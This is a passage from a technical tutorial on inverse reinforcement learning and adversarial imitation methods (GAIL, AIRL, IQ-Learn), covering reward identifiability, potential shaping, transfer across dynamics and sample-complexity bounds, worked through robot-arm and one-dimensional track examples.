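Matching the expert's occupancy measure exactly would be ideal if we knew it, but we only have a sample. For the seven-joint arm, a state and an action together take 21 numbers to describe, and ten demonstrations of 100 steps supply only 1,000 points in that 21-dimensional space. The recorded occupancy is zero everywhere else. To match it exactly, the learner could not enter a pose even a millimetre away from a recorded one, though the expert would have accepted that pose. If the starting position varies at all, no policy can match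 the recorded occupancy, and the costs of unrecorded pairs grow without bound. The same thing happened to the weight on the vase in the maximum entropy model when no demonstration passed close to the vase.

Every workable method therefore needs a regulariser, ψ. One option is to set ψ to zero for costs that are weighted sums of chosen features and to infinity for all others. Ho and Ermon showed that ψ* is then the distance between feature averages, which gives Abbeel and Ng's algorithm with an added entropy term. This option depends as heavily on well-chosen features as Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does.

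GAIL allows any cost that is negative everywhere, and charges each demonstrated pair the penalty

g(c) = −c − log(1 − eᶜ)

Substituting this into the conjugate cancels the terms in ρ_E c and leaves

max over c of { Σ ρ_π c + Σ ρ_E log(1 − eᶜ) }

With c = log D, this becomes Σ ρ_π log D + Σ ρ_E log(1 − D), the objective for training a classifier to separate learner from expert. Its maximum is, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only when they are equal. GAIL can therefore, in principle, imitate any expert exactly. In practice, a neural classifier gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so it doesn't treat every unrecorded pose as forbidden.

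### The classifier at convergence

For a fixed learner, the best classifier outputs D = ρ_π / (ρ_π + ρ_E). The table gives the resulting cost, log D, of the arm's three routes to the shelf for three different learners. The expert takes these routes with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and for simplicity we treat each route as a single action.

| Route | Expert | Learner takes the routes 25%, 25%, 50% | Learner takes the routes 90%, 5%, 5% | Learner matches the expert |
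|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short arc | 0.7 | −1.34 | −0.58 | −0.69 |
| Wide arc | 0.2 | −0.59 | −1.61 | −0.69 |
| Straight past the vase | 0.1 | −0.18 | −1.10 | −0.69 |

The short arc, the expert's favourite route, has the lowest cost against the first learner, as it should, but the highest cost against the second, which takes it too often. The classifier's output is a correction to the current learner, and it reflects the expert's preferences only relative to that learner. Once the learner matches the expert, D is one half for every pair and the cost is log ½ ≈ −0.69 for every route, so a new policy trained on that cost would learn nothing about the task.

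The regulariser leads to the same result, since g(c) is smallest at c = −log 2, the cost that corresponds to an undecided classifier. An entropy bonus for the policy would leave a small mismatch and so a faint trace of a cost, but Ho and Ermon used one on only one task. GAIL returns a policy but no usable cost, so Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis classify it as imitation, a separate category from IRL.

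Real training rarely reaches this ideal end point. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) applied GAIL to Klask, a table game in which players use pegs to strike a ball. The classifier's accuracy was only 55–60%, and its loss was about 0.68, close to the 0.693 of a classifier that always outputs one half. Yet the learner played poorly, so near-chance accuracy and loss do not prove that imitation has succeeded. The classifier's raw output did reflect a relevant feature. It fell steadily as the distance between peg and ball grew, and the reward used to train the expert had included that distance. However, the outputs covered too narrow a range to work well as a reward.

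The classifier can also fail in the opposite way, by separating the two groups perfectly. It then outputs probabilities near zero or one, whose logarithms can be very large in magnitude. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) reports that this leads to arbitrary policy updates. It also reports that the reward from an adversarial classifier was uneven and had high variance even before the separation was perfect, partly because the boundary between the two groups kept moving during training.

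How the algorithm converts D into a reward also matters. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) compared several conversions with all other settings identical, and attributed some of the poor results to rewards that were mostly negative. Under such a reward, a learner does best by ending the episode quickly, whatever the expert did. Ho and Ermon's cost, log D, instead favors longer episodes, because it is always negative and every additional step lowers the total cost. This helps a robot that is supposed to stay upright but could hurt one that is supposed to finish a task.

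### Keeping the cost inside the classifier

Finn and colleagues found a way to stop the cost from disappearing. A policy's own probabilities are known, so the classifier doesn't have to learn them. With D now standing for the probability that a trajectory τ came from the expert, they used

D(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ)), with p(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z

where q(τ) is the probability of τ under the current policy, and training adjusts only c and Z. Whatever the learner does, the best classifier is the one in which p equals the expert's own distribution. In the example of the three routes, log p would be −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30 against every learner in the table. When the learner matches the expert, D is still one half everywhere, but only because p has become equal to q. The cost remains inside p, where we can read it off.

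Finn and colleagues proved that training this classifier is equivalent to guided cost learning. The value of Z that minimises the classifier's loss is the importance-sampling estimate of the partition function, and both methods have the same gradients for the cost. They did not test the classifier, but Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) did in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The method failed on all but the simplest of four benchmark tasks, because a classifier of whole trajectories overfitted easily and gave the policy little useful guidance.

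Their own algorithm, adversarial IRL (AIRL), classifies single steps:

D(x, a) = exp(f(x, a)) / (exp(f(x, a)) + π(a|x))

The policy trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π, or f plus an entropy bonus. Moving to single steps makes f depend partly on the learner. For a fixed learner, the best f is the log-probability of the expert's action plus the log of the expert's frequency of visiting that state divided by the learner's. The second term disappears only when their state visits match.

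At convergence, f(x, a) = log π_E(a|x), where π_E is the expert's policy. In the maximum entropy model, this equals the action's advantage, which is the action's value minus the state's overall value. Such a reward is the expert's policy in another form, so moving the vase causes the same problem as it does for a cloned policy. Fu and colleagues call this reward "entangled" with the training environment.

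### Separating the reward from the dynamics

To separate the two, Fu and colleagues gave f a fixed structure:

f(x, a, x′) = g(x) + γ h(x′) − h(x)

Here x′ is the next state, g is the reward to be recovered, and h is a shaping term that absorbs whatever depends on the dynamics. The reason this can work is that, when the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward r depends only on the state, the advantage has the same structure:

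A(x, a) = r(x) + γ V(x′) − V(x)

V(x) is the value of a state, the highest total of future reward and entropy bonus that an agent can expect from there. Fu and colleagues proved that, under three conditions, if f converges to A, then g equals r and h equals V, each up to a constant. The constants are undetermined because adding k to h and (1 − γ)k to g leaves f unchanged.

The dynamics have to be deterministic. At convergence, f depends only on the probability of the expert's action, which is the same whichever next state follows. But h(x′) varies with the next state, so when one action can lead to states of different value, the structure cannot represent the correct f. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the separation as only approximate in this case.

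The true reward also has to depend on the state alone. This rules out an expert who cares about effort, because effort depends on torques, which are actions. Guided cost learning included a torque penalty, but a g that takes only the state as input cannot.

The last condition, decomposability, requires the dynamics to link all states. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links joins them. Consider a robot that moves one square at a time on a chessboard and can never stand still. It always moves from white to black or from black to white, so no chain links the two colours. We can then add 1 to h on white squares only, and compensate by adding 1 to g on white squares and subtracting γ from it on black ones. f stays exactly the same, and over a whole trajectory the changes to g add up to a constant that depends only on the starting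 square. But if we later let the robot stand still, it can collect the extra 1 at every step by staying on a white square. If it had been able to stand still during training, the two colours would have been linked, and the false reward would have changed f.

Fu and colleagues tested the theory on random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, in which only one state gave a reward. When g depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, and a policy trained on it was optimal under new dynamics. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered an advantage instead, and the new policy was only slightly better than random.

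The continuous experiments are less direct evidence about neural rewards because the reward term g was a linear function of its inputs, although the shaping term h was a neural network. AIRL can use a deep network for the reward, but these experiments did not show that such a reward transfers.

Fu and colleagues also warn that the reward at the end of training can be hard to optimise from scratch. It is fitted to the latest policy's samples, so it may no longer penalise the mistakes of earlier policies, which a new policy is likely to repeat. They reduced the problem by mixing in samples from the previous 20 iterations. The theorem also assumes that f is correct everywhere, but data can correct it only where the expert or the learner goes. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that in continuous spaces the expert's behaviour does not determine the reward in places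 the expert never visits. These limits apply to the reward that AIRL returns, but not to the policy.

### Disputes about AIRL

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the algorithm used to train the policy also affects the recovered reward. AIRL imitated better with soft actor-critic, a popular method that adds an entropy bonus to the reward. But they proved that the recovered reward then contains an extra term, the expected log-probability of the next action, which depends on the dynamics of the training environment. They recommend learning the reward with a method that has no entropy bonus, then using soft actor-critic to train a policy in the new environment. The extra term arises because their theorem assumes an expert who maximises reward alone and a learner that also maximises entropy. If the expert behaves as the maximum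 entropy model assumes, the argument for avoiding soft actor-critic is much weaker.

Zhang and colleagues also dispute the decomposability condition, using an example with three states. The middle state leads to all three with equal probability, and each outer state leads only to itself. They show that h need not be determined even though all the states are linked. This is right if a single action leads to the three outcomes by chance, because the data then constrain only the average of h over them. If the agent instead chooses the outcome through three different actions, each action gives its own equation, and together these determine h up to a constant. The example therefore counts against AIRL under random dynamics, which its recovery theorem does not cover.

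Zhang and colleagues propose a replacement condition on the rank of the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy. But that matrix averages over the expert's actions, which discards the separate equations. For any discount factor below 1, the averaged equation has a solution no matter what error the reward contains, so it cannot show that the reward is correct.

### IQ-Learn

AIRL still trains a reward against a policy, which can be unstable. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid the contest by learning a single function, Q(x, a). It represents the total reward to expect after taking action a in state x, including entropy bonuses for later choices. Everything else follows from it:

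V(x) = log Σₐ exp(Q(x, a))

π(a|x) = exp(Q(x, a) − V(x))

r(x, a) = Q(x, a) − γ E[V(x′)]

Suppose an action has Q = 5 and leads to a state with two actions, whose Q-values are 3 and 2. That state's value is log(e³ + e²) ≈ 3.31, and the policy there picks the better action 73% of the time. With γ = 0.99, the reward for the first action is 5 − 0.99 × 3.31 ≈ 1.72.

Because Q determines both the reward and the best policy for it, the search over costs and policies becomes a search for the Q that maximises

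J(Q) = E_expert[ φ(r(x, a)) ] − (1 − γ) E[ V(x₀) ]

The first term favours high rewards for what the expert did. The second subtracts the value of the starting states, which stops the method from raising every reward. The function φ contains the regulariser, and Garg and colleagues mostly used φ(r) = r − r²/4α, which penalises large rewards. J is concave in Q, so it has a single maximum. That guarantee does not hold when Q is a neural network, because J is not concave in the network's weights.

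With continuous actions, the sum in V becomes an integral that nobody can compute exactly, so IQ-Learn needs a second network for the policy, which it trains with soft actor-critic. Training alternates between the two networks, as in GAIL, but the policy has a definite target because the ideal policy for any given Q is known to be proportional to exp(Q).

IQ-Learn's reward, like GAIL's cost, depends on the mismatch between learner and expert. Garg and colleagues show that with the squared penalty, the best reward for a given policy is r = 2α(1 − ρ_π/ρ_E), which is zero when learner and expert match. The reward stays nonzero because the entropy bonus stops the learner just short of a perfect match. With α = 5, the solution for the three routes gives rewards of 0.41 for the short arc, −0.73 for the wide arc and −1.37 for the straight route. The learner takes them with probabilities 0.67, 0.21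 and 0.11, slightly more evenly than the expert does. The short arc's reward exceeds the wide arc's by 1.14, a little less than the 1.25 needed to reproduce the expert's choices exactly.

### Which reward IQ-Learn picks

Adding 2 to both Q-values in the next state of the earlier example doesn't change the policy. But it raises the value of that state by 2, which lowers the reward for the action leading there from 1.72 to −0.26. The reward for each action in the next state rises by 2. These changes cancel along every trajectory, so without the penalty, J is the same for both versions.

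Among all the rewards that imply a given policy, the penalty therefore selects the one with the smallest average square over the expert's data. At the optimum, the average reward over that data is exactly zero, regardless of how well the expert performed. This is a reasonable convention, but the demonstrations provide no evidence that the expert's actual reward follows it.

On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Garg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between recovered and true rewards in the environment where the learning took place. A correlation ignores differences in offset and scale, so the zero average doesn't reduce it. The researchers acknowledge that their rewards depend on that environment's dynamics, so the rewards can't simply be reused under different dynamics. They also describe a variant that learns rewards for states alone, which gave high rewards on all sides of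 the goal in a small maze. IQ-Learn returns both a policy and a reward, but the reward is less portable than the one AIRL aims for.

Random dynamics cause another difficulty. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, explains that one observed next state gives an unbiased estimate of a future value, but squaring the resulting error introduces a bias. IQ-Learn's penalty squares Q − γE[V(x′)]. An implementation that uses the single recorded next state therefore also penalises differences in value between the states that chance might have produced, which distorts the reward most where outcomes are least predictable.

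The penalty's reliance on expert data can also make training unstable. *RAPID* (2025), which teaches drones to fly around obstacles using camera images, instead uses a later version called LS-IQ, which applies the penalty to a mixture of expert and learner data and separately handles the states that end an episode.

### Fitting the policy first

Several recent methods start with the policy and then derive a reward. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) describes one of them, Coherent Soft Imitation Learning, which fits a policy by maximum likelihood, compares it with a reference policy to obtain a reward, and then trains a new policy on that reward. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) learns Q first and then fits a separate reward network to Q(x, a) − γV(x′). The policy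 leaves an offset undetermined, which the method sets using the fact that a finished task has no future value.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) estimates the expert's policy with an ordinary classifier and computes Q by regression. It requires the user to specify a normalisation, for example by fixing the reward of one action in every state. Its error bounds describe how accurately the method recovers, from limited data, the reward that satisfies this normalisation, but a different normalisation would give a different reward for the same behaviour.

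## What demonstrations cannot determine

IRL methods use a regulariser, a penalty or a convention to choose among the costs that fit the demonstrations. More demonstrations would settle some of these choices but not all. To find out which choices would remain, theorists assume the learner knows the expert's policy exactly, as if from infinitely many demonstrations, and ask which costs are still possible. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that in a fixed environment infinitely many costs may remain possible, whatever the policy.

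### The feasible set

The feasible set contains every cost under which the observed policy is optimal. Kamoutsi and colleagues describe it for continuous states and actions, assuming that both lie in bounded regions and that neither the cost nor the dynamics jump suddenly. A cost c belongs to the set if there is some function v of the state that satisfies two conditions:

1. c(x, a) + γ E[v(x′)] − v(x) ≥ 0 for every state and action.
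2. The same expression, integrated over the expert's occupancy measure, equals zero.

We can read v(x) as the lowest total cost any policy can achieve from state x. The expression is then the excess cost of an action, which is its immediate cost plus the lowest cost achievable afterwards, minus v(x). The first condition means that no action can do better than v. The second means that the expert's actions have no excess cost, so the expert achieves v.

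With limited data neither condition will hold exactly, so Kamoutsi and colleagues also allow an error of ε in each. They prove that this is the same as requiring the expert to be within ε(2 − γ)/(1 − γ) of optimal. At γ = 0.99 this bound is 101ε, so a small ε allows cost functions under which the expert performs noticeably worse than the best policy.

Rearranging the conditions gives a recipe for feasible costs:

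c(x, a) = e(x, a) + v(x) − γ E[v(x′)]

Here e is the excess cost, which can be any function that is never negative and is zero for the expert's actions, and v can be any function of the state, as long as both are smooth enough. Setting e to zero everywhere and v to C/(1 − γ) gives the constant cost C, so every constant cost is feasible. A constant cost makes all behaviour equally good, including the expert's.

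The recipe also shows that adding w(x) − γ E[w(x′)] to a feasible cost, for any function w, gives another feasible cost. This only replaces v with v + w, so the excess costs stay the same. Adding such a term is called potential shaping.

To exclude trivial solutions, Kamoutsi and colleagues require the excess cost, integrated over all states and actions, to equal 1. A constant cost fails because it has no excess anywhere. The constraint also fixes the scale, since doubling a cost doubles its excess. But it does not exclude shaped versions of a valid cost, because they have the same excess. The proof that it excludes constant costs requires the starting states to cover the whole space. If no policy can reach some region, lowering v there can create excess cost without violating either condition, and a constant cost may then satisfy the constraint.

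### Shaping a simple cost

Suppose a point moves along a track. Its position is x, the action is a push u, and the next position is x + u. The cost is x² + u², which penalizes both distance from zero and large pushes. The discount factor is 0.9. The best policy is u = −0.588x, which removes about 59% of the remaining distance at each step.

Now take w(x) = 5 sin(x). The shaped cost is

x² + u² + 5 sin(x) − 4.5 sin(x + u)

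The table compares two ways of moving from 4 to 0. Once the point is at rest at 0, neither function adds any further cost.

| Plan | Move | Original cost | Shaping term | Shaped cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three pushes | 4 to 2 | 20.00 | −7.88 | 12.12 |
| | 2 to 1 | 5.00 | 0.76 | 5.76 |
| | 1 to 0 | 2.00 | 4.21 | 6.21 |
| | Discounted total | 26.12 | −3.78 | 22.34 |
| One push | 4 to 0 | 32.00 | −3.78 | 28.22 |

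The shaping terms telescope because each step subtracts 0.9 times 5 sin of the next position, and the following step, discounted by a further 0.9, adds the same amount back. Only 5 sin(4) = −3.78 remains, which depends on where the point starts but not on what it does next. The three pushes are therefore better than the single push by 5.88 under both costs. The best policy's total falls by 3.78, from 25.41 to 21.63, and that policy is still the best.

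A plot of the two costs could still suggest very different aims. Under the original cost, a push of 2 to the left costs 8 at both x = 2 and x = −2. Under the shaped cost, the same push costs 12.55 at x = 2, where it moves the point to its target, and 0.05 at x = −2, where it moves the point further away. A reader might conclude that the expert likes moving left. But if the plot showed only the cost of standing still, the two curves would never differ by more than 0.5.

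### Why shaping matters when the dynamics change

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) cites a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell that potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment when the shaping term takes the actual next state as an input. A cost network that takes only the state and the action has to represent the next state through the dynamics it was trained under, so the result does not show that the ambiguity is harmless for such a network.

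In the example, the shaped cost contains sin(x + u), and x + u is the next position only while the motor works normally. Suppose the motor loses half its strength, so the next position is x + 0.5u. A point that starts at 0 should stay there, at a total cost of zero. Pushing by 0.4 and then resting at 0.2 forever has a true total cost of 0.52 but a shaped total cost of −0.34. A policy re-optimised on the shaped cost would therefore leave the target, even though that cost was valid for the original motor.

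AIRL's shaping term avoids this problem when Fu and colleagues' conditions hold, because it takes the next state as an input and the user can discard it after training.

### What an inconsistent expert reveals

A perfectly consistent expert shows which action is best but not how much worse the others are. On the track, excess costs of (u + 0.588x)² and 1,000(u + 0.588x)² both fit the expert's pushes.

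The maximum entropy model resolves this by assuming that experts make costly mistakes less often. Cao and colleagues call such an expert entropy-regularised, and use a parameter λ to set how inconsistent the expert is. The expression in Kamoutsi's first condition then equals −λ log π(a|x), with v now including the value of future entropy. With λ = 1, the expert's pushes on the track scatter around −0.588x with a standard deviation of 0.45. The learner can calculate from this spread that a push one unit away from the best push adds 2.43 to the total cost.

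Cao and colleagues prove that, written as costs, the functions consistent with such a policy are exactly

c(x, a) = −λ log π(a|x) + v(x) − γ E[v(x′)]

where v can again be any function of the state. The policy now determines the first term, so the only remaining freedom is shaping. Constant costs no longer fit every policy, but adding a constant to a valid cost still makes no difference.

The remaining ambiguity can be counted when states and actions are finite. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues with 10 states and 5 actions, the reward had 50 unknown values. The policy provided only 40 independent numbers, because the five probabilities in each state add to one, so 10 values were left undetermined, one per state. They gave the learner the exact policy and dynamics and fitted a reward from six random starting points. The resulting policies were almost identical to the expert's, with errors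 of around one in ten thousand, but the rewards were wrong, which Cao and colleagues note was not due to statistical error.

Setting v to zero gives the cost −λ log π(a|x). For λ = 1, this is the negative of the entangled reward that AIRL recovers without its shaping term. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls the corresponding reward myopic, since an agent that maximises it has no reason to look ahead. Behavioural cloning estimates π, so it already produces a valid cost for the training environment. If an IRL method returns a different cost, the difference must come from its assumptions or from data about other environments.

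*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also extends the result to continuous spaces, where the cost is also undetermined in places the expert never visits. An entropy-regularised expert occasionally tries every action, so with unlimited demonstrations the only places it never visits are those it cannot reach.

These results depend on the assumed link between mistakes and costs. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the true relationship between people's preferences and behaviour is practically impossible to capture fully in a simple model. If the scatter on the track came from a trembling hand, the figure of 2.43 would measure the tremor rather than what the expert cares about. The learner also has to know λ, because doubling both λ and the cost leaves the policy unchanged.

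### Directions that no demonstration can reveal

For costs that are weighted sums of features, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) examines which changes in the weights a learner could detect. Demonstrations contain information about a change if it alters the expert's best policy, and the more the policy changes, the fewer demonstrations the learner needs. If the policy stays the same, the loss is flat in that direction and no number of demonstrations will reveal the change. The identifiable subspace consists of the directions at right angles to all the flat ones.

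The track gives a small example. Let the cost be a weighted sum of x², xu and u², with true weights of 1, 0 and 1. Shaping with w(x) = βx² gives

(1 + 0.1β)x² − 1.8β xu + (1 − 0.9β)u²

For β = 1 this is 1.1x² − 1.8xu + 0.1u². It produces the same average push, −0.588x, and the same spread, but the weight on effort, which was equal to the weight on position, is now one eleventh of it. The policy has two parameters, a slope and a spread, which cannot determine three weights. With a million demonstrations, we could estimate the slope and spread more precisely, but every value of β would still fit.

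Restricting the form of the cost can remove the ambiguity. If we know that the cost has no xu term, β must be zero and we can recover the true weights. The demonstrations cannot confirm such a restriction, although they can sometimes contradict one. Cao and colleagues show that when a quadratic reward depends only on the state, the policy must have a particular slope. On the track, an expert with no cost for effort would push straight to zero on average, with u = −x. The observed slope is −0.588, which rules out a quadratic cost on position alone.

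### What a second set of dynamics adds

Changing the motor provides information that more demonstrations with the original one cannot. At half strength, an expert with the true cost pushes by −0.702x on average. The cost with β = 1, which fitted the original behaviour perfectly, predicts −0.861x. The costs that fit the weaker motor form a different family:

(1 + 0.1β)x² − 0.9β xu + (1 − 0.225β)u²

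Only the true cost belongs to both families. β can differ between the two families, but matching the weights on x² forces the two values to be equal, and matching the weights on xu then forces both to be zero.

Cao and colleagues prove more generally that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if the only shaping terms they share are constants. The environments can differ in their dynamics or in the expert's discount factor. In their numerical example, they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25 to the original policy for 0.95. All six runs then recovered the reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large as before. Varying the discount factor is easy in a simulation but harder with people, since we rarely know how much someone discounts the future.

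How well a recovered reward transfers depends on how much the dynamics differ. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures this difference by principal angles, which generalise the angle between two lines to spaces with more dimensions. The first angle is always zero, because constants are shaping terms in every environment. A larger second angle makes the reward transfer better.

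In the three-weight example, each motor gives a line of possible costs. The lines for full and half strength cross at about 13 degrees. If the second motor had 90% of the original strength instead, the lines would cross at only about 2 degrees, and a small error in the measured slope or spread would move the crossing point a long way. Two nearly identical environments can therefore determine the cost in theory but require very many demonstrations.

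The method also assumes that the expert has the same cost in both environments and behaves equally well in each. Someone who has just picked up a heavier tool may need practice before their movements reflect their preferences. If the learner interprets their early clumsiness as a response to the new dynamics, the two families may cross at the wrong cost, or not at all. Villin and colleagues propose letting the learner choose which environment to use next when several are available.

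### Demonstrators who are not optimal

The original feasible set assumes an optimal expert. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) instead assume a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal. For finite states and actions, they fix the scale of the reward and find all the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its limit, losing at most ε compared with the best policy.

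A less careful demonstrator can supply information that an optimal expert never reveals. If the demonstrator always goes straight past the vase, and we know that this route costs at most 3 units more than the best one, we get an upper limit on the cost of passing close to the vase.

Adding a demonstrator can shrink the feasible set but cannot enlarge it, provided the stated limits are correct. Kim and colleagues prove that the set must shrink if the new demonstrator has a small enough ε and spends enough time on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited. If the earlier demonstrators visited 100 pairs and the new one spends a fifth of the time on other pairs, an ε below 0.2/100 = 0.002 is small enough. This condition is demanding, but the set can also shrink when it is not met.

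Kim and colleagues prove that a varied group of poor demonstrators can rule out all the seriously wrong rewards, if each such reward would make some demonstrator exceed their limit on suboptimality. These limits have to be reasonably tight, since a generous limit rules out very little, but one that is too strict can exclude the true reward.

The test used a grid of 20 by 20 cells with 20 portals, and each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The learned reward was used to score both the truly optimal policy and the policy that was best under that reward, to see how far the first fell short of the second. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. For a maximum entropy method it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method treated the demonstrators' frequent detours as evidence of what they wanted.

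A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it would get a perfect score of zero on this measure. Kim and colleagues avoid such rewards by choosing the reward that most favors the demonstrators over a policy known to be poor. But their recovery theorems concern the whole set of rewards they choose from, and guarantee only that this set approaches rewards under which the truly optimal policy is optimal. The reward may also still contain a shaping term, which changes every policy's total reward by the same amount. Such a term does not affect how far any demonstrator falls short of optimal, so demonstrations within one environment cannot reveal it, whether the demonstrators are good or bad.

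The method also needs the values of ε, which are often unknown. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data. The answer then depends partly on how the user tunes the limits.

### What more data can settle

| What is uncertain | Do more demonstrations in the same environment help? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Costs in places that the expert can reach but has not yet visited | Yes | Assuming that similar states have similar costs |
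| How much worse the rejected actions are | Yes, if the expert makes costly mistakes less often | Demonstrators with known limits on their shortfall |
| Costs in places that the expert cannot reach | No | New starting points or dynamics that make them reachable |
| Shaping terms | No | Sufficiently different dynamics, or a restriction on the form of the cost |
| The overall scale | No | Knowing how inconsistent the expert is, or choosing a convention |
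| An added constant | No | Choosing a convention |

Adding a constant to the cost or changing its scale seldom matters, although a constant can change the best behaviour if the agent can end a task early. Shaping matters most for transfer, because a shaped cost can work perfectly in training and fail when the dynamics change.

With both kinds of uncertainty, several different cost functions fit the same demonstrations. One way to tell the two kinds apart is to re-optimise a policy on each cost function under the training dynamics. If the policies differ in states that the expert can reach, further demonstrations there could show which cost function is wrong. If the policies are the same, including how often they make each mistake, no further demonstrations in that environment can distinguish the cost functions.

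## How many demonstrations theory requires

More demonstrations can determine the cost at states the expert visits, but a continuous space may have a vast number of these states. The number of demonstrations needed depends mostly on prior assumptions about the cost.

### Counting cells

Suppose we assume only that the cost varies smoothly, and we want to resolve it to one tenth of each input's range. With two inputs, this divides the space into 10 × 10 = 100 cells. Fourteen numbers describe the robot arm's state and seven describe its torques. If the vase and the target on the shelf can also move, their positions add three coordinates each, which makes 27 inputs and 10²⁷ cells. A demonstration with 60 recorded states passes through at most 60 cells. Two demonstrations could in principle cover the two-input space, but the 27-input space would need more than 10²⁵.

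If the cost is instead a weighted sum of three known features, such as distance travelled, closeness to the vase and tilt of the cup, only three weights are unknown. Every demonstration provides some evidence about them, wherever it goes.

Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, explain why a fully general method is unlikely to avoid this growth. If each of d coordinates can take 10 values, there are 10ᵈ combined states. If the dynamics can connect those states in any way, the coordinates provide no useful structure, and the problem is as hard as one with 10ᵈ unrelated states.

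The count of 10²⁷ cells is still a worst case. Most of them contain poses and torques that no competent movement would include, and a learner that only has to imitate the expert can largely ignore them. If the cost is smoother, so that its slope also changes gradually, cells about three times as wide give similar accuracy, which reduces the count to roughly 3 × 10¹³. If the cost depends only on the distance between hand and vase, ten cells are enough once the learner has found this dependence.

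A neural network may achieve some of these savings without being designed to. Because its weights are shared, evidence about one cell changes its estimates for many others, and gradient descent tends to fit broad trends before fine detail. A general quadratic in 27 inputs, the kind of cost that Finn and colleagues' network started from, has 406 coefficients, which is far fewer than 10²⁷ but far more than three. These properties reduce the number of demonstrations needed only if they suit the expert's cost. Fitting broad trends first would be a handicap if the expert's cost jumped at exactly ten centimetres from the vase.

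### Faster rates for linear rewards

For costs with a known set of features, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves how quickly the imitation error falls as the number of demonstrations, n, grows. It measures this error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the log of the ratio of the expert's probability to the learner's, averaged over the expert's trajectories. The divergence is zero only when the expert and the learner have the same distribution over trajectories.

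The theorem shows that, with n demonstrations, the divergence above the minimum that the available weights allow falls as 1/n. Earlier results for IRL gave only 1/√n. Cutting this excess tenfold would take ten times as many demonstrations at the new rate and a hundred times as many at the old one.

If the dynamics are deterministic and the expert's reward is a weighted sum of the d features, the expected divergence after n demonstrations is about d/(2n) for large n. With three features, 150 demonstrations bring it down to 0.01, while 300 features would take 15,000. The formula does not depend on the number of state dimensions, so a robot with fourteen state variables and one with fourteen thousand would need the same number of demonstrations if three known features described each expert's reward.

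The faster rate arises because the loss is approximately quadratic near its minimum. We can write it as ½hθ², where h is the curvature and θ is the distance of the weights from the minimum. Replacing the expert's true behaviour with a sample of n demonstrations adds a linear term eθ, where e is the error in the average features and shrinks as 1/√n. This term moves the minimum by e/h, and the true loss at the new point is e²/(2h) above its lowest value, which is of order 1/n. Much of the proof shows that h cannot change abruptly as the weights change, so the argument holds for a finite number of demonstrations.

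The theorem covers general continuous states and actions, and the expert does not have to visit every state. But it needs several other assumptions:

- The features are bounded, and the demonstrations are independent and have a fixed length.
- The learner models the expert as entropy-regularised.
- The learner can find the best policy for any set of weights, so it needs the dynamics or a good simulator.
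- Every change in the weights alters behaviour. If some changes have no effect, as with shaping, the result applies only to the remaining directions.
- The number of demonstrations exceeds a threshold, which rises as the flattest direction of the loss becomes flatter.

If no weights reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly, the estimate still approaches the best available weights at the same rate. More demonstrations do not remove the mismatch that those weights leave.

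### Imitating well and measuring a weight

The theorem also shows that the squared error in the weights falls as 1/n, so halving the error takes four times as many demonstrations. The theorem scales each error by its effect on behaviour, so a large error in a weight that rarely affects the expert's choices counts as a small one.

Suppose, for example, that the arm's true cost is 1 per metre travelled plus 2 per second near the vase, so that of the three routes, the expert takes the one straight past the vase in 3.5% of demonstrations. For a large number n of demonstrations, the standard error of the estimated vase weight is about 3.5/√n, or 0.11 when n is 1,000.

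If the true vase weight is 5, the expert goes straight past the vase only about 3 times in 10,000. The standard error becomes 36/√n, and reducing it to 0.11 takes about 109,000 demonstrations. For large n, the expected divergence is still about 1/n in both cases because there are two features, so an expert who avoids the vase more strictly is no harder to imitate. But measuring the strength of the preference takes about a hundred times as many demonstrations. That strength would matter if something later blocked both arcs and the robot had to choose between passing the vase and giving up.

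### The limits of better estimators

A better algorithm could not improve much on the rate for the weights. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for any estimator and large enough n, there is an expert for whom the squared error is at least cλd/n with probability at least 1/2. The parameter λ describes how inconsistent the expert is. When the dynamics are deterministic and the model is correct, this lower bound matches the upper bound except for logarithmic factors.

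The proof constructs at least 8ᵈ candidate weight vectors so close together that a learner with n demonstrations cannot reliably tell them apart. The result holds even if the learner already knows that the true weights lie in some tiny region. But the constant c in the proof is only about 0.00014, so the bound shows how the requirement grows without giving a useful minimum number of demonstrations.

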